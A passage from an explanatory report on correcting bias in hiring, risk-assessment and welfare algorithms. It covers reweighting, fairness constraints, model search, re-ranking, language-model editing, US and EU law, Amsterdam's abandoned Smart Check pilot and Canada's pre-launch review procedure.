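Two better-known corrections did worse. One removes everything that correlates with gender from the embeddings. This pushes admission rates towards equality even if one group is better qualified, and the resulting class had lower scores. The other averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removed the slight preference for women that arose because the embeddings lacked some information, and left women worse off than their original scores justified.

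### Reweighting the training data

A developer can keep the labels and change how much each past case counts. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised a common formula, which gives a person in group $g$ with outcome $y$ this weight:

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Suppose a company's records show that it hired 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. Each hired woman gets a weight of 1.33 and each rejected woman 0.86, while each hired man gets 0.80 and each rejected man 1.20. In the weighted data, the company hired 400 men and 400 women, so sex no longer predicts the outcome.

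The formula treats the whole gap as a mistake, though part of it may not be. It does not change individual labels, so if managers rejected the most assertive women, those women still count as failures and the model will learn to reject others like them. When a group has only a handful of successes, their weights become large and the model depends on a few people. Bias can also return after launch, as it did when Amsterdam piloted a reweighted model for detecting welfare fraud.

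### Adding a fairness constraint

Training a model usually means adjusting it until its errors on past cases are as small as possible. A developer can add a penalty for disparity, so that the model gives up some accuracy for more equal results. HireVue's patent adds up the errors for each group separately, scaled so that the largest group does not dominate, and then adds a penalty:

$$E = E_A + E_B + E_C + \dots + P$$

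$P$ is a fixed penalty if the model breaks the four-fifths rule and zero otherwise. A model with an impact ratio of 0.79 therefore gets the same penalty as one with a ratio of 0.30, which gives training little guidance on how to improve the model. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues add that with many groups, each term has less influence and training may never settle on a useful model. They found no reports showing that HireVue had validated the idea.

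Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the COMPAS data to test a constraint that pushes a model to flag Black defendants and others at the same rate. Without the constraint, their model made the existing disparity worse. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers then tightened the constraint over a series of models. The most equal model was 31% less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else.

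Their article uses its terms for the two kinds of error inconsistently, but its explanation implies the following. The number of Black defendants whom the model wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number it rated low risk who were later rearrested rose from 107 to 250. For other defendants, wrong high-risk ratings fell from 27 to 1 and missed rearrests rose from 124 to 171. Such a steep fall in wrong high-risk ratings suggests that the constrained model rates hardly anyone high risk, which equalises the error rates without better distinguishing people who will be rearrested from those who won't. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests are a biased measure of crime, but even then the change would be harmless only if most of the 143 additional missed rearrests among Black defendants were unfounded.

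Constraining a model on one fairness measure also changes how it performs on the others. When base rates differ between groups, a model forced to flag each group at the same rate will usually lose calibration or predictive parity, for the reasons given in proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Searching for an equally accurate model

A constraint may be unnecessary if an equally good but fairer model exists. Black, Koepke and colleagues point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai) that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. These models can make different predictions about individuals, so their results for groups can differ too. A developer can train a few hundred models with different features, settings and random starting points, discard those that predict noticeably worse, and choose the remaining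 model with the smallest disparity between groups.

Suppose such a search leaves two candidates, each tested on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the employer hires everyone the model advances.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 300 | 280 |
| Women advanced | 210 | 238 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Share who succeed in the job | 62% | 61% |
| Successful hires | 316 | 316 |
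| Unsuccessful hires | 194 | 202 |

Model 2 passes the four-fifths rule and selects as many good employees as model 1. Its only visible drawback is eight more hires who don't work out. That might justify keeping model 1 if each failure were dangerous or very expensive, as with trainee pilots, but it would be a weak reason at a call centre. If the employer had exactly 510 places, 311 of the people hired using model 2 would succeed, five fewer than with model 1.

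Even that advantage may not be real. With about 500 hires per model, each success rate has a margin of error of around four percentage points. An employer would need roughly 37,000 hires under each model to reliably detect a true difference of one point. If "success" means a good rating from managers who underrate women, the figures also understate how well model 2 does.

Before switching, the employer should still check whether model 2 treats older applicants or Black women worse than model 1 does, which a comparison of men and women would hide. The employer should also test both models on applicants whose data was not used in the search. Model 2's ratio of 0.85 may be partly due to luck, because the best of several hundred models on one set of data tends to do worse on the next. If model 2 passes both checks, the employer would struggle to justify keeping model 1.

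Pymetrics built a version of this search into its product. For each client, it trained models on the game results of successful employees and released one only if it passed the four-fifths rule on a reference group of past players. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an outside audit of this process by researchers at Northeastern University, who inspected the source code and data and confirmed that the software tested for adverse impact as the company claimed. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees. The audit did not cover whether the games predict job performance.

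The audit established that Pymetrics ran its test correctly, but it covered less than many clients probably assumed. The test used a reference group, not each employer's applicants. Those applicants may differ from the reference group, so a ratio that passes before launch can fail afterwards. This is one likely reason for the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found at individual positions.

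### Re-ranking the results

A company that cannot or will not retrain its model can reorder the model's results instead. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this for recruiters' searches. The software calculates the share of women among the people who match a search. It then fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring person remaining unless one sex has fallen below its share, in which case it chooses the highest-scoring person of that sex. If 40% of the matches are women, the first five results include at least two women and the first ten at least four.

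In a live experiment at LinkedIn, re-ranking candidates nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results and did not affect the company's business measures. LinkedIn then applied it to all users of its recruiting product. Re-ranking disadvantages people who lose a few places on the list, but only slightly if the scores near the top are close together.

Re-ranking only reorders the candidates a search returns, so if the search terms exclude most qualified women, the list will reflect a pool with few women in it. It also cannot control what recruiters do next. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested similar re-ranking with people choosing workers from a simulated hiring site. It generally helped the under-represented group, but the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. LinkedIn's researchers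 have also changed their thinking, and in a 2023 paper they distinguished whether a model treats everyone equally from whether the product as a whole is equitable. They test for equal treatment by checking whether a score means the same thing for each group.

### Setting different cut-offs

The crudest correction is to set a separate cut-off for each group. An employer using model 1 could lower the women's cut-off until 240 women advanced, which would bring the impact ratio to 0.80. The extra 30 women would have lower scores than any man who advanced, so if a given score means the same chance of success for both sexes, they would succeed less often than those men. If the tool systematically underrates women, a lower cut-off would correct the error, but the employer would need evidence that it does underrate them.

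A related strategy is to include group membership as an input and let the model learn how to use it. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020) tested this in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under US federal supervision, all assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to predict arrest for a violent crime. They compared a model that left race out, one that tried to neutralise its effects, and one that included it. The models ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between score and race ranged from 0 to 0.21. Including race could give the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates.

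This result suggests that a fair model need not be blind to race. This may be because an old arrest is less predictive of future violence in a heavily policed group. A model that includes race can give such an arrest less weight for that group, while a blind model has to treat it the same way for everyone. The result is based on arrest records, though, so it shares the weaknesses of that label.

### Instructing and editing language models

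Employers who rent a language model from its developer can't retrain it, so many tell it to be fair. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that when they asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, not to discriminate, its bias in hiring decisions more than doubled. Other wordings made it reject every applicant.

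The developers' own corrections can evidently help some groups and hurt another. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had been through post-training, the stage meant to bring them into line with human values, chose women 13% more often than identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often. In ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, all these effects were larger afterward, and the penalty for disability more than doubled. Human employers do much worse, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in past field experiments.

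The direction of bias also changes between versions. Gao and colleagues found a preference for White names in OpenAI's 2023 model. The 2024 model favored Black names by 0.61 percentage points, and the 2026 model showed no gap. An employer that had added a bonus to offset the 2023 result would have created a new bias a year later.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove race and sex from its calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about, for example, Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. They then changed every list of numbers $v$ as follows:

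$$v' = v - \sum_d \left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right) u_d$$

Here $u_d$ is the direction for race or sex, $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the text's position along it, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. The correction moves every CV to 4, including one that started at 5.5, so the CVs no longer differ along that direction.

Interview rates in realistic tests on open models differed by up to 11 percentage points before the edit, and usually by less than 1 point and never more than 2.5 afterwards. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 percentage points, for Mistral Small, and 3.7, for one version of Gemma 3. A cruder edit, which set the position to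 zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Nguyen and Tan had less success. They looked for the part of the model's internal numbers that represented race and replaced it with the average across races. This cut Gemma 2B's bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. But when they presented the same applicants as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut acceptance rates from about 40% to below 6%. It also failed to correct bias in a small Llama model's hiring decisions. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models than Karvonen and Marks did, and edited one layer rather than all of them. Either difference could explain their weaker results. Neither team tried the method in a working recruitment system.

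A model can also pass an altered-case test while still containing information about race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions inside a model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, and found no racial gap in its decisions. But the model's internal numbers for the two applications in a pair diverged more and more from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified that difference and fed it back into the middle layers, nearly all the decisions they tested in one direction reversed. Nobody would do this to a hiring tool by accident, but the researchers also found that retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of numerical settings could make it consistently biased. An employer that customises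 a model after it has passed an audit should therefore test it again.

Anyone who edits a model to remove information about a characteristic should check that the information is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a standard procedure. Researchers train one new classifier to recover the characteristic from the edited numbers and another to perform the original task. The edit has worked if the first classifier does little better than guessing and the second does about as well as before the edit.

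### What US law allows

US law forbids some of these corrections. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming, in which public employment agencies ranked applicants on an aptitude test only against others of the same race. The ban rules out the separate cut-off for women in the example above. It may also cover re-ranking by sex, depending on whether a court would call a recruiter's search a test.

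The ban does not cover risk scores in courts, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does. A score that used race as an input would face the strictest form of judicial review, which makes Skeem and Lowenkamp's best-performing option hard to adopt. Courts have been more willing to allow sex as an input. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take sex into account because doing so made it more accurate.

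The leading case on when employers may throw out a test's results is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did much better than Black ones. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. An employer may throw out results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

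Timing therefore matters when an employer chooses between models 1 and 2. An employer that compares them before anyone applies is designing a test, but one that scores real applicants with model 1, dislikes the result and switches to model 2 looks much more like New Haven.

Lawyers disagree about whether even the early choice is safe. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that many methods that take account of race to remove bias are not disparate treatment. Model 2 applies the same rule to every applicant, and nobody has a right to be judged by model 1. Title VII also lets plaintiffs win a disparate-impact case by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, so it would be odd if adopting that alternative were illegal.

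Critics can argue that an employer who picks model 2 because it advances more women has made a decision because of sex, and that the men who lost their places can complain. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions strengthened that argument, although it concerned a different law. Isley and colleagues warn that removing gender from a model's data might itself count as illegal "balancing", because it pushes the groups towards equal admission rates. The federal retreat from disparate impact adds to the risk, because employers with less reason to fear such claims have a weaker justification for acting on race or sex. The safest course is probably to run the search before launch, use group data only for testing, and record why the chosen model suits the job.

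### How European law differs

EU law has no specific ban on adjusting test scores, but setting separate cut-offs for men and women would usually be direct discrimination, which employers can rarely justify. The main exception is positive action for an under-represented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favour. An automatic bonus for women would probably be unlawful for the same reason as Bremen's rule. Using sex to break ties might be lawful if a person assessed each candidate individually.

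Choosing a less discriminatory model looks legally safer in Europe than in the US. The AI Act will require providers of hiring tools to look for bias and correct it, whereas no US federal statute expressly requires such a search. European law also has a close counterpart to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, which employers must justify as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues explain that in the UK, whose Equality Act grew out of EU law, a tribunal compares the share of each group that the practice disadvantages, and no fixed ratio proves or disproves bias. Official guidance says that an employer whose only aim is to cut costs cannot expect to justify the practice. A British employer that kept model 1 just to avoid the expense of eight unsuccessful hires would therefore have a poor defence.

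## What technical correction cannot repair

A developer can correct a model by every lawful method and still release a tool that treats people unfairly. The label the model learns to predict may still be wrong, the correction may help one group at another's expense, and future applicants may differ from past ones. Someone also has to decide which disparity matters most and whether to predict the outcome at all. Amsterdam faced all four problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Smart Check is not a hiring or justice tool, but few organisations have documented a correction so fully. The city gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and results for each group.

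### Amsterdam's welfare model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

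Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged scores above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on more recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants.

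Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
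| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's article.

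The developers reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past applicants whom caseworkers had judged worth investigating, and did the opposite among the rest. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

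The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. The bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed.

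The city gives a more favorable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on false positives. The journalists' account is probably more reliable because it rests on counts for each group, which city staff calculated at the journalists' request. But the journalists never saw individual cases, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

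In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink later told the council he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

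### The label was still a caseworker's opinion

Reweighting did not change the caseworkers' past judgements. Smart Check's label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff interpreted this subjectively. Investigators made the same kind of judgement when they decided which of the model's flags were mistaken. Any error that caseworkers and investigators shared would therefore have affected both the model and its test.

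Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers correctly label all of these errors as serious, but in the second group they also label 50 people's harmless mistakes as serious. A model flags 200 people in the first group and 250 in the second, including everyone the caseworkers labelled. Auditors who rely on the caseworkers' labels count 100 wrongful flags in each group and conclude that the model is fair, but it actually wrongly flagged 100 people in the first group and 150 in the second.

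A flawed label also distorts estimates of the trade-offs involved in correcting an algorithm. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai base their argument about criminal justice on this point. They are responding to researchers such as Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a risk score can meet the common definitions of fairness only by giving up some public safety. That claim holds if arrests measure crime equally well in every group, but it may fail if they don't.

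In a hypothetical case, two groups of defendants reoffend equally often, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. A model ranks the defendants in each group by risk. In both groups, 70 of the 100 highest-ranked defendants reoffend, as do 30 of the next 50 and 25 of the 50 after that. Because the model was trained on arrests, it flags 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second. A fairness constraint makes it flag 150 in each.

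| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, first group | 200 | 150 |
| Flagged, second group | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 195 | 200 |
| Flagged people whom police rearrest | 128 | 120 |

An analyst with only arrest records would report that fairness had cost eight correct predictions. In fact the model now finds five more reoffenders.

The example depends on an assumption that nobody can check, though. The same arrest counts could arise if police caught reoffenders equally often in both groups, and then the loss of eight would be real. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, but they acknowledge that no reliable data could settle the question. Their argument shows that a drop in measured accuracy does not automatically harm society, but it does not support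 their stronger conclusion that fairness constraints leave the accuracy that matters intact in the case of COMPAS.

### Correcting for one group can hurt another

Amsterdam corrected its model only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after the reweighting. The city had not noticed because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

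A correction can unintentionally shift wrongful flags from one group to another. Suppose migrants change address more often than other people, and parents more often have an irregular income. A model that learns to rely less on addresses will probably rely more on income, and will then wrongly flag fewer migrants and more parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that the corrected model could still discriminate against people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women. For example, it might wrongly flag 10 of 100 Dutch men, 10 of 100 Dutch women, 5 of 100 migrant men and 15 of 100 migrant women. The rate of wrongful flags would be 10% for both Dutch applicants and migrants, but migrant women would be three times as likely as migrant men to face a needless investigation.

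The city could easily have tested for parenthood, but testing more characteristics in combination soon leaves too few applications in each group to compare reliably. Dividing applicants by two sexes, four age bands, three types of nationality and three types of parenthood gives 72 groups, so the pilot's 1,600 applications would average about 22 per group. If the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, an auditor would be comparing groups with about two wrongful flags each.

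### A fair result on old cases may not last

Smart Check was trained on applications unlike the ones it later scored. Caseworkers had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The model had learned from people someone already suspected. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains why the model flagged too many applicants in the pilot, and says the city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

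The applicants may have changed. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of people with an irregular income and 5% of people with a steady one. In the test data, 40% of both migrants and Dutch applicants have irregular incomes, so the model wrongly flags 15% of each group. The next year, the share with irregular incomes rises to 60% among Dutch applicants and falls to 30% among migrants. The same model now wrongly flags 20% of Dutch applicants and 12.5% of migrants. An employer's impact ratio could shift in the same way if the employer starts advertising on a different website.

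The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women. The z-test for selection rates gives 1.4, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would give a z of 2.1, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore more defensible than it sounds, at least for a gap of this size.

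Either explanation is a reason to distrust a fairness claim based only on past cases. Before the pilot, the city wrote in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still makes this claim, although it now lists the model as out of use.

### Choosing a disparity, and whether to predict at all

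Three of the four measures in Amsterdam's results suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. If the city had prioritized that measure, it would have set out to help Dutch applicants instead.

Reducing the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened the gap in the share of flags that are wrong. Cutting wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants usually means dropping the least certain flags, which are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose that for every 100 non-Dutch applicants, a model drops ten flags, four of them wrong and six right. Wrongful flags fall from 17.7 to 13.7, matching the Dutch figure. But the share of flags that are wrong also falls, from 33% to 32%, while for Dutch applicants it stays at 40%. Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off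 as mathematically guaranteed. That is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

The law does not settle the choice either. Amsterdam published a fairness handbook in 2022, and the Dutch government has issued several other guides, but *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

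Some of Smart Check's critics objected to the whole project, whatever its error rates. The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing age and some other variables, which dealt with the council's complaint about discrimination but not its objection to scoring everyone. De Zwart likewise argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

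That suggestion would use much the same technology and data for a different purpose. Measuring Smart Check's errors could not show which purpose was better, but it is relevant to part of the objection. A model that had actually halved the number of needless investigations would have been much easier to call proportionate than one that increased them.

### Are people any easier to correct?

The best reply to these four arguments is that most of them apply to people too. Caseworkers also act on flawed impressions, treat some combinations of groups worse than others and meet new kinds of applicant. While testing Smart Check, the city examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The pilot model that was supposed to replace them was biased in the same direction.

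Developers can also measure the effects of changing a model in ways that are impossible with a caseworker. Amsterdam's team altered the weights, ran the new version on the same old applications and measured the difference. A manager who retrains caseworkers cannot have them judge last year's applications again with no memory of the first time. Smart Check's developers could also see exactly how much an applicant's address affected a decision, which a caseworker cannot report, because they had chosen a type of model that shows each feature's contribution.

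When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, objected that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

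This reply is strong, but it assumes that an organisation will use its ability to measure a model and that the correction will hold. Amsterdam measured its model, but the correction did not hold. The pilot also could not answer the central question of whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly because, as Lighthouse Reports explains, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot. Groot Wassink stopped the model because the city could not rule out discrimination, a standard the caseworkers would also have failed.

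In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison, in a field experiment on recruitment. On behalf of an organisation, they advertised three kinds of technology job in the US and received 3,296 applications. Of those they invited to record answers to five standard questions, 1,019 applicants finished and supplied enough data to analyse. A widely used commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and professional recruiters scored the recordings by the same criteria.

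On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored women 0.11 lower, though the recruiters' gap could be due to chance. The tool scored Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants 0.19 higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the tool's scores. About a year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found that the tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work or held a senior post.

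The tool had learned from experts' ratings of more than 125,000 earlier interviews, but it avoided some habits of individual recruiters, whose scores drifted over the working day and who let an applicant's first answer influence how they judged the rest. This is good evidence that a model trained on human judgements can predict better than a particular set of humans.

The comparison with recruiters is weaker evidence that the model is fairer. Getting a job or a senior title depends on other employers' decisions, which may also be biased, so the outcome has the same weakness as "was hired". A tool can also predict better overall and still overrate one group. And because the recruiters heard or saw the applicants while the tool had only text, some of the difference may come from the information each had rather than how well each used it. A better comparison would give recruiters the same transcripts.

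The experiment also found a disparity that adjusting the scores could not fix. When Avery and colleagues asked applicants only to confirm their interest, 85% did so, with no difference between men and women. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, and women were 5 percentage points less likely to do so than men. To keep those women, an employer would have to change the interview, because the scoring model never receives their answers. In a separate survey experiment, people regarded recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and thought they would face more competition.

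### What more data could settle

Standard research methods could have addressed several of Amsterdam's problems. The city could have had two caseworkers judge the same applications independently, without seeing the applicant's nationality, to find out how much the label depended on the caseworker. It could have had the model and the caseworkers assess the same applicants for long enough to tell whether a 22% gap was due to chance. It could also have added parents to the bias analysis and reset the cut-off for a population in which few applications need investigating.

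Even these steps involve choices that a data scientist has no authority to make. The best way to learn how often applicants no one suspects make serious errors is to investigate a random sample of them, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. Someone has to decide whether better data justifies intruding on these people. Setting the cut-off also means deciding how many needless home visits the city will accept for each error it finds.

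Other disagreements would remain however much data was collected. Officials had to choose between spreading wrongful investigations equally across groups and making a flag equally reliable for each group. They also had to decide whether a new model must be free of discrimination or only better than the caseworkers, and whether a 3% fraud rate justified scoring every applicant. An employer must similarly decide which groups to test and whether to score recorded interviews at all. A court must decide whether to use predictions of missed hearings to detain people or to send them reminders.

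In Amsterdam, elected councillors had the clearest authority to make these choices but were the last to consider them. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, but the councillors learned of it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. It did not debate whether the model should continue until the following spring, after Groot Wassink had already stopped it.

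## Human review before launch

A pre-launch review lets people reject a tool while that is still easy, a chance Amsterdam's councillors never had. It protects applicants and defendants only if the reviewers recognise bias in the evidence they receive and someone has the power to act on their findings.

### Canada's procedure

Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess the risk of any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person, and to have experts review the system if the risk is above a certain level. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended these rules to internal decisions such as hiring.

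A department begins by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If the project earns at least 80% of the precaution points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the 169 risk points, puts the project in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, up to 25%) to Level IV (very high impact, above 75%). The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the second version.

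Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needs the approval of the department's most senior official, and a person must make the final decision in each case. A Level II system needs neither. Suppose a CV ranker scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which makes it Level III. If its precautions earn 62 points, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it becomes Level II. A department that reports good precautions can therefore end up with fewer safeguards in practice.

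Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the instructions tell a department in that position to choose the lowest-scoring option. If this took six points off the ranker's score of 90, the result would be 84, just under half, and the ranker would again be Level II. Being unable to say where the training data came from should raise a department's risk score.

Systems at Level II and above also need a peer review. When Canada introduced this requirement in 2019, it had no experience of such reviews, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. The Government of Canada issued detailed instructions in January 2025 in its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At least one expert must take part, or two at Level IV. The government strongly recommends using several at every level, so that the review covers both the statistics and the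 ethics. It also suggests consulting people from affected groups where possible.

The reviewers first check the questionnaire, where they may catch anything the department has conveniently left unknown. They then examine the department's documents, including the results of its bias tests and any other models it considered, but they need not rerun the tests. Their report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the report and the department's response before the launch. The department must also publish the report, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

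The reviewers advise the officials who make the decision. Under the 2023 directive, only a Level IV system needs approval from outside the department, which must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

### What reviewers need before they can approve a tool

An employer buying a CV ranker could copy most of this. Its reviewers should include someone who knows the job and someone who can check the statistics, but not the manager who chose the product. Canada's list of suggested documents is long, and for a hiring tool these matter most:

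| Evidence | Reasonable ground for refusal |
|---|---|
| Intended use, including the job, the cut-off and what recruiters will do with the score | The vendor tested the tool only on other jobs or at another cut-off |
| Selection rates for each group, with ranges | A large gap that nobody can justify, or too little data to detect one |
| Known failures, such as accents that the software transcribes badly | The failures fall mainly on a protected group, and applicants have no other way to apply |
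| Alternatives considered, including other models and the current process | Another option works as well and has a smaller gap |

Reviewers should agree on grounds for refusal before they see any results, because people can nearly always explain away a disappointing figure afterwards. Suppose the employer tries the ranker on past applications from 300 men and 300 women, and it advances 75 men and 57 women. The impact ratio is 0.76, but z is only 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.56 to 1.03, so the tool might be badly biased or not biased at all.

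If reviewers may refuse a tool only when they can prove bias, they will have to approve this ranker. If the vendor has to show that the tool is acceptable, the reviewers will refuse it or ask for more data. With the same selection rates, about 70 more applicants of each sex would make the gap statistically significant. The second rule seems better for a tool that will reject thousands of people, because the vendor and the employer can gather more evidence and the applicants can't.

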